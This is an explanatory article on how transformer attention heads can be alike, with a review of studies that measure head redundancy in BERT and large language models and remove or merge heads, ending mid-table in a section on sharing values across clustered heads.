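# Measuring duplication and functional similarity among attention heads

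## What an attention head computes and how two heads can be alike

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most current language models now use this neural-network design. Even a small model has many heads. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 144, with 12 in each of its 12 layers. Many of a model's heads look alike. If this means some are redundant, engineers can reduce computation and storage, and researchers who explain models by identifying what each part does have fewer functions to find. But heads can be alike in several senses, and following what a head does with its input shows how two heads can be alike in one sense and different in another.

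### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

Both parts add their results to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every head reads from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays there unless a later part subtracts it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores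 into probabilities for the next token.

### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink $x_i$ to a much shorter query, key and value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_{\text{head}}$:

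$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The division is meant to help training. If the entries are independent with variance 1, the sum has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores leave the next step with almost no gradient. Models that generate text from left to right also set $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position uses information from later tokens.

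The next step, the softmax, turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The table $A$ is the attention pattern. The head uses it to take a weighted sum of the values, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the result to full length:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

The head adds this output, $h_i$, to the residual stream. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) instead concatenates the short result vectors of all heads and multiplies the combined vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent, so we can speak of a single head's output.

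Queries, keys and values drop out if one substitutes them away. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes given what it reads. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768, but each has rank at most 64 (it can act along at most 64 independent directions), because the head's queries, keys and values are vectors of 64 numbers.

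### Why a layer has many heads

Vaswani and colleagues argued that several heads let a model attend to different positions and different "representation subspaces", whereas a single head would average them together. Their model used eight heads of width 64 instead of one head of width 512, which takes about the same amount of computation.

A more concrete reason follows from the formulas. What a head writes depends on the token it reads from, and the position it writes to only affects how strongly it writes. So a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found such errors in small trained models. Two heads avoid the problem if one attends to "keep" from "in" and the other attends to it from "at".

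The evidence for the subspace argument is more mixed. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) tested it by reconstructing a token's full vector from one head's value vector, with almost no loss of information. In those models, at least, the heads did not each receive a separate part of the token's vector. Elhage and colleagues, however, describe the value vector as a bottleneck and report that models sometimes use a second head with the same attention pattern to move more information. If that is common, matching attention patterns are weak evidence that one of the heads is redundant.

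### Cached keys and shared keys

A language model generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and compares each new query with the stored keys. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) describes loading this cache from memory at every step as a severe bottleneck. Multi-query attention, an earlier remedy, shares a single key-value head among all the query heads. *GQA* proposes grouped-query attention as a compromise, in which each group of query heads shares one key-value head.

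They converted T5 XXL, a large Google text model, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then training for a further 5% of the original steps. Over seven summarization, translation and question-answering datasets the results were:

| Version | Key-value heads | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | one per query head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query | 8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |
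| Multi-query | 1 | 0.24 | 46.6 |

The grouped version already worked reasonably well straight after the averaging, while the multi-query version needed the extra training to be usable.

In grouped-query attention, the query heads in a group share keys and values by construction and differ only in $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so a perfect match between their keys is not evidence of what the model learned.

### Five senses of "alike"

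Two heads can have:

- the same attention pattern, meaning that their tables $A$ match on the texts tested;
- the same internal vectors, meaning that their queries, keys or values match. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a looser version, in which a fixed linear map turns one head's vectors into the other's;
- the same weight subspaces, meaning that their matrices read from, or write to, the same set of directions in the residual stream. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, score this from the angles between the two sets, without running any text. The score goes from 0 to $d_{\text{head}}$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small;
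- the same output, meaning that the vectors $h_i$ match;
- the same effect on predictions, meaning that the model's next-token probabilities change in the same way when either head is gone.

Testing whether two heads have the same effect requires ablation, which means replacing a head's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and observing what changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 50,000 ablations on 34 transformers, run to study induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

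If two heads in the same layer have equal QK and OV matrices and handle position in the same way, they have the same attention pattern, output and effect on every input. This may not hold for heads in different layers, because they read different residual streams.

Such heads can still have different internal vectors. Multiplying a head's queries by any invertible matrix $M$ and its keys by the inverse transpose of $M$ leaves all the scores unchanged. $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be changed together in a similar way without affecting the head's output. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that, under conditions that randomly initialized weights generally meet, two attention layers of the same size compute the same function only if they differ by at most these changes and the order of their heads. Their proof does not cover position encoding.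 Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In these models, only some choices of $M$, including plain rescaling, preserve the scores, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes, while the changes to $W_V$ and $W_O$ work as before. Comparing raw queries or keys number by number can therefore make heads that compute the same function look unrelated. Allowing a linear map between them removes this problem.

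The exchange leaves a head's subspaces unchanged, because $M$ recombines the directions the head reads without adding any. Heads with the same QK and OV matrices therefore have the same subspaces, provided the matrices have full rank. But heads with the same subspaces can behave very differently. For example, flipping the sign of every number in $W_Q$ leaves its subspace unchanged, but makes the head attend most to the tokens it used to attend to least.

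One head's keys can linearly predict another's exactly, for every possible input, only if the subspace that the second head's key matrix reads lies within the subspace that the first one reads. On real text, a weaker condition is enough, because residual stream vectors do not spread evenly over all 768 directions.

Two heads in the same layer with equal outputs have equal effects, because removing either one leaves the same sum of head outputs. But equal effects don't imply equal outputs, since two heads that can each be removed without changing anything have equal effects and may have nothing else in common.

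### Same pattern, different output

Take three tokens with residual stream vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and two heads that both give them attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted sum is the same for both:

$$0.6\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(1,1) = (0.7,\ 0.4)$$

Now suppose one head's OV matrix keeps only the first coordinate and the other's keeps only the second. The outputs are $(0.7, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$. The heads' attention patterns match perfectly, but their outputs are orthogonal.

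When two heads have the same attention pattern, their combined output equals that of a single head with that pattern whose OV matrix is the sum of theirs. But one head may be too narrow to implement that sum. In the example, each OV matrix has rank one and their sum has rank two, so a head of width one cannot replace the pair. In GPT-2 small, the sum could have rank up to 128, but a head has width 64.

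There is a case where width is no obstacle. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, point out that any head splits exactly into two with the same QK matrix, one carrying a fraction $\alpha$ of the OV matrix and the other carrying $1-\alpha$. Heads related in this way are true duplicates, and merging them loses nothing. Between this case and the orthogonal one the attention patterns are no help, because they are identical in both. (Patterns can also match for a duller reason, when both heads put most of their weight on the first token, an attention sink.)

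### Different pattern, same output

Two heads can attend to different positions and still write identical outputs. In the text "the cat and the dog", for example, two heads in the first layer might write to the position of "dog", one giving 0.9 of its attention to the first "the" and 0.1 to the second, and the other doing the reverse. If both copies of "the" have the vector $(1,0)$, and the heads have equal OV matrices that pass it on unchanged, each head writes $0.9\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(1,0) = (1,0)$.

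This depends on the two copies having the same vector, as they do in the first layer of a model with rotary encoding, which leaves position out of the residual stream. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token at the start, so the copies differ. In deeper layers of any model, the vector for the second "the" will usually contain information from the words before it.

The effect can also occur without repeated words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when a text has more tokens than the value vector has numbers, there are generally many different sets of attention weights that give exactly the same head output. They worked with BERT, a Google model whose heads have width 64. With 128 tokens, each row of the attention pattern can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output, while its weights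 still add up to one. They also computed "effective attention", the part of the pattern that affects the output. It equals the raw pattern for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differs from it more as texts get longer.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objected that this analysis covers only the second half of a head's computation, after the attention weights have been calculated. A head calculates those weights from queries and keys, so the size of the key vector matters too. This is a fair point about what a given head could produce. But two heads have different queries and keys, so different attention patterns still don't imply different outputs.

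Tran and colleagues prove that if all the heads in a layer have different QK matrices, no head can exactly reproduce another's output on every input. They describe this as each head playing "its own unique role". But the theorem rules out only exact equality over all possible inputs, so two heads could still agree closely on every sentence anyone is likely to write. In trained models, similarity between heads is a matter of degree and depends on which texts one tests.

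Researchers have drawn three conclusions about attention heads that look alike. Some think the heads are duplicates, so one can replace the others. Others think they share some parts, mainly their keys, but have separate values. Still others think they function differently in ways the usual comparisons miss.

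## Evidence from BERT that heads with matching attention are duplicates

The first strong support for the view that look-alike heads are duplicates came from studies of BERT between 2019 and 2021. Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion tokens of English to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Its heads can therefore attend to tokens on both sides, unlike those of GPT-2, which writes text from left to right. The base version has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Every input begins with a special start token and ends with a separator token, and a two-part input has another separator between the parts. These special tokens strongly affect how similar the heads look.

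Researchers measured how closely the attention patterns of BERT's heads match, found that the matches barely depend on the text, and then removed most of the heads with little loss of accuracy. Later work has checked parts of this on newer models, some more thoroughly than others.

### Distances between attention patterns

Since each row of an attention pattern adds up to one, the usual tools for comparing probability distributions apply. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two rows $p$ and $q$ with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

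$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log_2 \frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

It is 0 bits for identical rows and 1 bit for rows that have no token in common. Take the rows (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with midpoint (0.65, 0.25, 0.1). The third token adds nothing, because both heads give it the same weight. The two sums are

$$0.7\log_2\tfrac{0.7}{0.65} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.25} \approx 0.0105, \qquad 0.6\log_2\tfrac{0.6}{0.65} + 0.3\log_2\tfrac{0.3}{0.25} \approx 0.0096$$

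and their average is about 0.010 bits, so the rows are close to identical. To compare two heads, researchers add up or average this number over all the tokens in many texts.

Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which normally means the square root of the divergence, and three other row-by-row distances. These are 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the rows, $(1-r)/2$ where $r$ is their correlation, and 1 minus the Bhattacharyya coefficient $\sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}$, which measures overlap. Here are all four for the pair above, and for a second pair in which both heads put 0.9 of their attention on one token and the rest on different tokens:

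| Distance | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Cosine | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Correlation | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.007 | 0.100 |

The second pair is closer by cosine and correlation but much further apart by the other two distances. The largest weights dominate cosine similarity, so two heads that share one heavily attended token have a high similarity however they distribute the rest of their attention.

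Researchers still use these distances. Some flatten the whole attention pattern into one list and compute a single cosine, which gives more influence to rows with concentrated attention. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) averages that cosine over prompts and over the other heads in a layer to score how common a head is. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses $1-r$ to cluster 20 heads in each of 17 models. It merges groups by their average distance and stops at 0.5, so a cluster can contain two heads whose correlation with each other is below 0.5.

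### A map of BERT's heads

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, summed over tokens, for each of the 10,296 pairs of heads. They displayed the results with multidimensional scaling, which places each head at a point in the plane so that the distances between points match the measured divergences as closely as possible.

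The map had several clear clusters, which often corresponded to behaviors already identified by other means. Heads in the same layer often lay fairly close together. A two-dimensional map can't reproduce all the distances between heads exactly, so it is better evidence of rough grouping than of a match between two particular heads.

Clark and colleagues found this similarity a bit surprising, because an earlier experiment had improved a translation model by encouraging its heads to behave differently. They suggested attention dropout as a possible cause. It sets some attention weights to zero at random during training, so a model might benefit from having spare copies of a head.

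Clark and colleagues' other measurements suggest a less interesting cause of the similarity. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, which would get about 1/64 if the heads spread their attention evenly. They argued that this attention is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. From layer 5 onward, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions. In head 10 of layer 8, which links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, words that aren't nouns attend mostly to the separator.

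Head 11 in the same layer links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, so the two heads do different things. But direct objects and determiners make up a small part of any text, so a distance summed over all tokens mostly measures how the heads attend from other tokens. If both heads attend mainly to the separator from those tokens, they will look like near-duplicates.

Similar attention patterns also appear in later models, but the evidence is thinner. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) shows very similar patterns for three randomly chosen heads from one layer of GPT2-XL, on one sample. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared patterns from five newer language models on one exam question. A few principal components (the directions along which the patterns vary most) captured more than half of the variance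 across all heads and layers, partly because of attention sinks. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) measured smaller cosine distances between heads in a standard Llama model than in a redesigned transformer that subtracts one attention pattern from another.

### Recurring types of pattern

A second line of evidence sorts heads by the shape of their patterns. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, inspected patterns from BERT models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding. They found five recurring types:

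- vertical stripes, mostly attention to the start and separator tokens;
- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token;
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals;
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence;
- heterogeneous patterns, with no distinct structure.

Kovaleva and colleagues labeled about 400 attention patterns by hand, trained an image classifier on them (F1 score 0.86), and applied it to up to 1,000 examples per task. The share of heterogeneous patterns ranged from 32% on MRPC, a paraphrase task, to 61% on QQP, a duplicate-question task. The rest fell into the four simple types. The researchers concluded that BERT has many more parameters than it needs.

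They also disabled heads by making them attend equally to every token. On every task, disabling a single head could improve the score, with the largest gain ranging from 0.1 points on STS-B, which scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, to 1.2 on MRPC. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, disabling the first layer raised the score by 3.2 points. The best of 144 attempts on the same data will look good partly by luck, but on MRPC and RTE even disabling a random head helped on average. This shows that many heads are dispensable one at a time, but not that they are duplicates, because disabling a head that does nothing useful would also do no harm.

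Two heads can also share a type and have very different attention patterns. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token. All nine would count as diagonal, but a head from the first group and one from the second mostly attend to different tokens.

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, described each head with 21 numbers instead of relying on visual judgment. One is the share of attention a token gives to itself. Four are the shares it gives to the start token, the separator, commas and periods. The other 16 are the shares it gives to successive bands of distance, each a sixteenth of the text long. They averaged these numbers over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, for all 384 heads of BERT-large, a version with 24 layers of 16 heads.

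Then they ran k-means clustering, which assigns each head to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centers, moves each center to the average of its heads, and repeats. They chose four clusters because a two-dimensional plot showed four groups. Three or five clusters were also stable, but people could not tell the resulting patterns apart. To measure stability, they fitted the clustering ten times, each time on a random half of the data. The fits all agreed 96.0% of the time for the pre-trained model and between 94.4% and 96.3% of the time for versions fine-tuned on three tasks.

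That is good evidence that the groups of similar profiles are reproducible, but heads with similar profiles can attend to different tokens. The distance bands count tokens to the left and right together, so a head that attends only to the previous token has the same 21-number profile as one that attends only to the next token.

Guan and colleagues also removed whole types of heads from a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD, without training it further. They either set the attention weights of a type to zero, so that its heads output zero, or spread the attention evenly over all tokens. The intact model scored 82.9%.

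| Type | Share of heads | Accuracy with weights at zero | Accuracy with even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (broad, long-range) | 26% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal | 26% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical | 13% | 81.4% | 53.2% |

The model does almost as well without any vertical heads, so it can't be relying on a duplicate left in place. Making these heads attend evenly does far more damage than silencing them, which fits Clark and colleagues' account of attention to special tokens as a way for a head to have little effect. The diagonal heads are indispensable as a group. Because each run removed every head of one type, the runs don't show whether one or two diagonal heads could replace all 98, which is the question that matters for duplication.

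The typology holds up on newer models, with a shift toward attention sinks. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, matched the attention patterns of GPT-2 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series to nine geometric templates on 20 passages. With 512 tokens of text, the attention-sink template fit best in 69% of cases for GPT-2 and in 67% and 80% for the smaller and larger Qwen models. Heads with this label kept it on 96% to 99% of passages. The other heads kept their usual label on only 64% to 74%, so heads are easy to sort largely because sinks are stable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four types of heads in Google's Gemma-3-4B and reports that heads appear to keep their type when the input changes, but this is based on visual inspection.

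In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) found more complicated results in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. They clustered each head's attention patterns separately, using about 110,000 samples per head. In the smallest model, most heads produced only a few kinds of pattern. In the two larger models, some heads produced a wide variety, so an average profile describes those heads poorly.

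### The redundancy matrix

Bian and colleagues returned to comparing pairs of heads rather than types. Their 144-by-144 redundancy matrix gives the average distance between every two heads in BERT-base, and they treated small distances as redundancy. They computed the matrix on eight GLUE tasks, using up to 1,000 examples from each.

Besides the four row-by-row distances, they used three measures that compare whole attention patterns: distance correlation, the Procrustes coefficient and canonical correlation. Distance correlation measures the distances between the rows within each head's pattern, then correlates the two heads' sets of distances. The result can be very different from that of a row-by-row comparison. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always to the next. Their rows don't overlap, so the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is 1, the maximum. But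 within each head, any two rows differ by the same amount, except at the ends of the text, so distance correlation treats the heads as almost identical. The Procrustes coefficient and canonical correlation would also miss the difference, because the first allows for a rotation and the second for a linear map.

Only the row-by-row distances directly test whether one head's attention could replace another's. The other three measures detect that two patterns have a similar structure, possibly over different tokens.

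In both families, heads in the same or neighboring layers were closer together than heads in distant layers, but the larger groups differed. The row-by-row distances split the model into layers 1 to 4, 5 to 10 and 11 to 12, with the last two groups forming a larger cluster. The whole-pattern distances gave less distinct groups. The middle ten layers were close to each other, and the heads of the first and last layers were especially close to others in their own layer. Within each family the matrices correlated strongly, so the choice between the four row-by-row distances matters much less than the choice of family.

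Fine-tuning barely changed the matrix. On CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical, the average entry moved by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the matrices before and after fine-tuning were highly correlated for every task and distance. Kovaleva and colleagues had used cosine similarity to compare each head with itself before and after fine-tuning, and found that the last two layers changed the most on all tasks but QQP. Both results can hold because the last two layers contain only 24 of the 144 heads, so averaging over all pairs dilutes their changes.

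Most surprisingly, when Bian and colleagues fed BERT 1,000 sequences of random tokens, the redundancy matrix still correlated highly with the ones from real text. Someone who thinks the heads are duplicates can take this as a sign that the redundancy is built into the weights. The result is also useful in practice, because one could find the redundant heads without any data from the task.

But random tokens have no grammar, so any similarity that remains on them can't come from heads processing grammar in the same way. Bian and colleagues suspected that it comes from the start and separator tokens, which dominate the attention of some heads. This is plausible, because a head that attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply will presumably do so nearly all the time on random tokens, and two heads with different functions would then look the same. (Attention sinks raise the same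 concern for models in general.) Some of the similarity may also come from heads that attend to the previous or next token. These heads work on any input, so their similarity could be real. Leaving the special tokens out of the comparison and rescaling the remaining weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

A high correlation between two distance matrices shows only that roughly the same pairs of heads are closest on random and on real input. The distances themselves could still differ.

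Katzy and colleagues ran a similar check on StarCoder2, drawing every token at random from the vocabulary. Few recognizable patterns remained, and the square-like structures they had found on real code were absent. They looked at example patterns and did not compute distances between heads, so this doesn't directly contradict Bian and colleagues, but it suggests that patterns in these models depend more on the content of the text. The role of special tokens also varies. Sharma and Fard (2022), in *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, trained a BERT-base model on Java code with BERT's original training objectives and found that its heads paid little attention to the start and separator tokens. The heads attended more to identifiers, such as class names, and to punctuation, such as semicolons and braces.

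### Dropout as a possible cause

Bian and colleagues also tested Clark and colleagues' guess about dropout. They trained BERT models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, varying two dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. Attention dropout acts inside the heads, and hidden dropout acts on the layer that combines the heads' outputs. Both rates are normally 0.1.

Measured by distance correlation, heads became more similar as dropout increased, almost without exception, and the average distance fell from about 0.5 to about 0.4. The average Jensen-Shannon distance followed no simple trend. It fell until a dropout rate of 0.2, rose, and then dropped sharply at the highest rates, staying between roughly 0.56 and 0.61. Hidden dropout had a larger effect than attention dropout, the kind Clark and colleagues had suspected.

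So dropout has some influence on matching patterns, but it doesn't look like their main cause. The averages also show that most pairs of heads aren't close, since a distance of 0.6 is far from 0. The evidence for duplicates comes from the clusters inside the matrix.

### Removing most of the heads

If the heads in a cluster are duplicates, one of them should be enough. Bian and colleagues tried this as follows.

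1. They fed random token sequences to the pre-trained model and computed a redundancy matrix.
2. They chose the share of heads to remove, which fixed the number of clusters. Removing 75% leaves 36 clusters, and removing 85% leaves 22.
3. They grouped the heads with spectral clustering. This method treats the heads as a network with stronger links between closer heads, uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to give each head a short list of coordinates, and then clusters those coordinates.
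4. They gave each head a silhouette score, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the heads in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.75. They used this score to pick the representative head of each cluster.
5. They deleted the weights of all the other heads and fine-tuned what was left on each task, ten times.

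Removing 85% of the heads lowered performance by less than 5% on four of the eight tasks (SST-2, MRPC, QQP and RTE). On MNLI and QNLI, which like RTE test whether one text follows from another, removing 75% of the heads kept the loss under 5%, but removing 85% did not. The losses were largest on CoLA and STS-B.

A loss of 5% matters. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive from negative movie reviews, the fine-tuned BERT of Kovaleva and colleagues scored 92%. Losing almost 5% would raise its error rate from 8% to nearly 13%.

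Bian and colleagues suggested that scores on CoLA and STS-B were poor because the tasks' small validation sets make results fluctuate. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because removing 85% of the heads did little harm on RTE and MRPC, which are smaller than STS-B. Kovaleva and colleagues list 2,700 examples for RTE, 5,800 for MRPC and 8,600 for STS-B. Judging grammar or giving a graded similarity score may depend more on what the removed heads did.

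The method removed heads from the first four layers first, and from the last layers as well once it had to remove more. It kept some heads in the middle layers at almost any pruning ratio, and it always kept four heads in layer 11 and three in layer 12 at ratios up to 75%. Bian and colleagues observed that performance suffered at the extreme ratios, where these seven heads were removed too. If the seven had been duplicates of the heads that remained, removing them should have done little harm, but so many other heads were also gone that the damage can't be attributed to these seven.

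The main difficulty with the experiment is that fine-tuning in the last step changed the surviving weights, so the final score doesn't show that the remaining 22 or 36 heads already performed the functions of the removed ones. Those heads or the feed-forward layers may have learned the functions during fine-tuning, or the task may not have needed them. Kovaleva and colleagues' results show roughly how much fine-tuning can do by itself. They fine-tuned a BERT with random weights instead of pre-trained ones, and it still reached 80.5% on SST-2, compared with 92% for the pre-trained model. On QNLI the same procedure gave 49.5% against 84.4%, so keeping QNLI performance with a quarter of the heads is the more impressive result.

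Even true duplicates might need some retraining. If two heads in a layer are identical and one is removed, their joint contribution to the residual stream is halved, and the remaining head has to write twice as strongly to compensate. Fine-tuning would fix this easily. So needing fine-tuning wouldn't count against duplication, but a good score after fine-tuning is only weak evidence for it.

We also cannot tell how much the clustering contributed, because Bian and colleagues left comparisons with other pruning methods to future work. If 36 heads chosen at random did equally well after fine-tuning, the result would show that BERT has more heads than these tasks require, but not which heads resemble each other.

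A cleaner test keeps every head's values but makes the heads in a cluster share one attention pattern, without further training. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that, in such a test, one pattern was enough for all 32 heads in a layer of a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four.

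## Letting one head's attention stand in for a cluster in large language models

Several groups have made heads in large language models use each other's attention patterns without retraining, mostly to make the models faster. Their results are the best evidence for the duplication view.

Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ sit in the same layer and $a$ is the representative head. After the substitution, head $b$ writes

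$$\tilde h_i^{\,b} = W_O^{\,b} \sum_j A_{ij}^{\,a}\, v_j^{\,b}$$

and the error, compared with its normal output, is

$$\tilde h_i^{\,b} - h_i^{\,b} = W_O^{\,b} \sum_j \left(A_{ij}^{\,a} - A_{ij}^{\,b}\right) v_j^{\,b}$$

Replacing head $b$'s attention with head $a$'s causes little error if the two patterns nearly match, or if they differ only on tokens whose values contribute little. But even close patterns can give noticeably different outputs. For example, suppose the attention rows are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for $a$ and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for $b$, and head $b$'s values on the three tokens are 1, 4 and 2. Head $b$'s normal output is $0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.0$. With $a$'s attention it is $0.7 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.7$, which is 15% lower.

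Head $a$'s values don't appear in either formula, so the substitution can't show that the two heads move the same information, however well it works.

### Sharing queries and keys while the model runs

Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024), in *CHAI*, ran this test on three models from Meta: OPT-66B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-33B. CHAI stands for clustered head attention. They first took the attention weights of the 32 heads in one layer of LLaMA-7B at a single step of text generation and correlated every pair of heads. Three clusters emerged, with correlations above 0.95 inside each. Heads 12 and 26 formed one, heads 20 and 25 another, and the remaining 28 heads the third. Averaged over 1,024 samples of web text from a collection called C4, correlations were very low in the first layer and rose toward the later ones. (Some of this may come from attention to the first token, where several LLaMA-7B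 heads concentrated in their example sentence.)

The method works as follows.

1. Once per model, they run the 1,024 C4 samples and cluster each layer's heads, trying different numbers of clusters. For each number they record the clustering error, which is the sum of squared distances from the heads to their nearest cluster center. The error falls as clusters are added, and they choose the number at which it levels off. This is called an elbow plot. Each layer gets its own number, which stays the same for every later dataset.
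2. For each new request, the model processes the first five tokens with ordinary attention.
3. K-means then sorts each layer's heads into the chosen number of clusters, using their attention on those five tokens.
4. For the rest of the request, only the representative head of each cluster computes queries, keys and an attention pattern. The other heads borrow that pattern, and the software drops their keys from the cache.
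5. Every head applies the borrowed pattern to its own values, all of which stay in the cache.

They chose five tokens because clusters rarely changed after that point when they recomputed them during generation.

For LLaMA-7B, the method shrinks the key-value cache by up to 21.4%. It drops only keys, which take up half the cache, so this saving means dropping about 43% of them. In an average layer, roughly 14 of the 32 heads lose their keys, and about 18 still compute their own attention. The layer with three clusters, where 29 heads could reuse another head's attention, is therefore far from typical.

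The time to produce the first token fell by a factor of up to 1.73 at a length of 2,048 tokens. Each later token came about five times faster, excluding clustering time.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks covering common sense, school science and reading. They compared CHAI with a static version, which uses the clusters found on C4 for every request. The table gives the accuracy of the intact model and the change in percentage points.

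| Model | Version | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Intact | 79.8 | 76.1 | 47.5 | 72.8 | 76.0 |
| | CHAI | −2.0 | −3.2 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| | Static clusters | −4.0 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | Intact | 82.1 | 82.8 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| | CHAI | 0 | −0.14 | −0.21 | +0.9 | −0.04 |
| | Static clusters | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −3.7 | −1.5 |
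| OPT-66B | Intact | 78.4 | 71.1 | 41.6 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| | CHAI | −0.15 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| | Static clusters | −1.35 | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The largest loss is 3.2 points, and the losses on the two bigger models are close to zero. This is a strong result for a method that changes a model's attention without retraining.

They also merged 4, 8, 16 or 24 randomly chosen heads in LLaMA-7B. CHAI gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation, but they published this comparison only as a plot for that model. It deserves fuller treatment, because if random groups of heads could share attention with almost as little loss of accuracy, a small loss would be weak evidence that the heads in a cluster are alike.

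Dropping heads altogether was much more harmful. DejaVu, an earlier method, skips heads that spread their attention almost evenly over the previous tokens. Agarwal and colleagues found such heads in OPT-66B, where DejaVu lost at most 4 points at 50% sparsity. They found none in LLaMA-7B, where DejaVu lost 3 to 7 points at 10% sparsity and 19 to 51 points at 50%. The comparison is loose because the two methods pick heads by different rules, but it suggests that a head with a replaceable attention pattern can still contribute something the model needs through its values.

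### Replacing the values as well

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by making each head in a cluster reuse the representative head's values along with its attention:

| Version | ARC-Challenge | PIQA |
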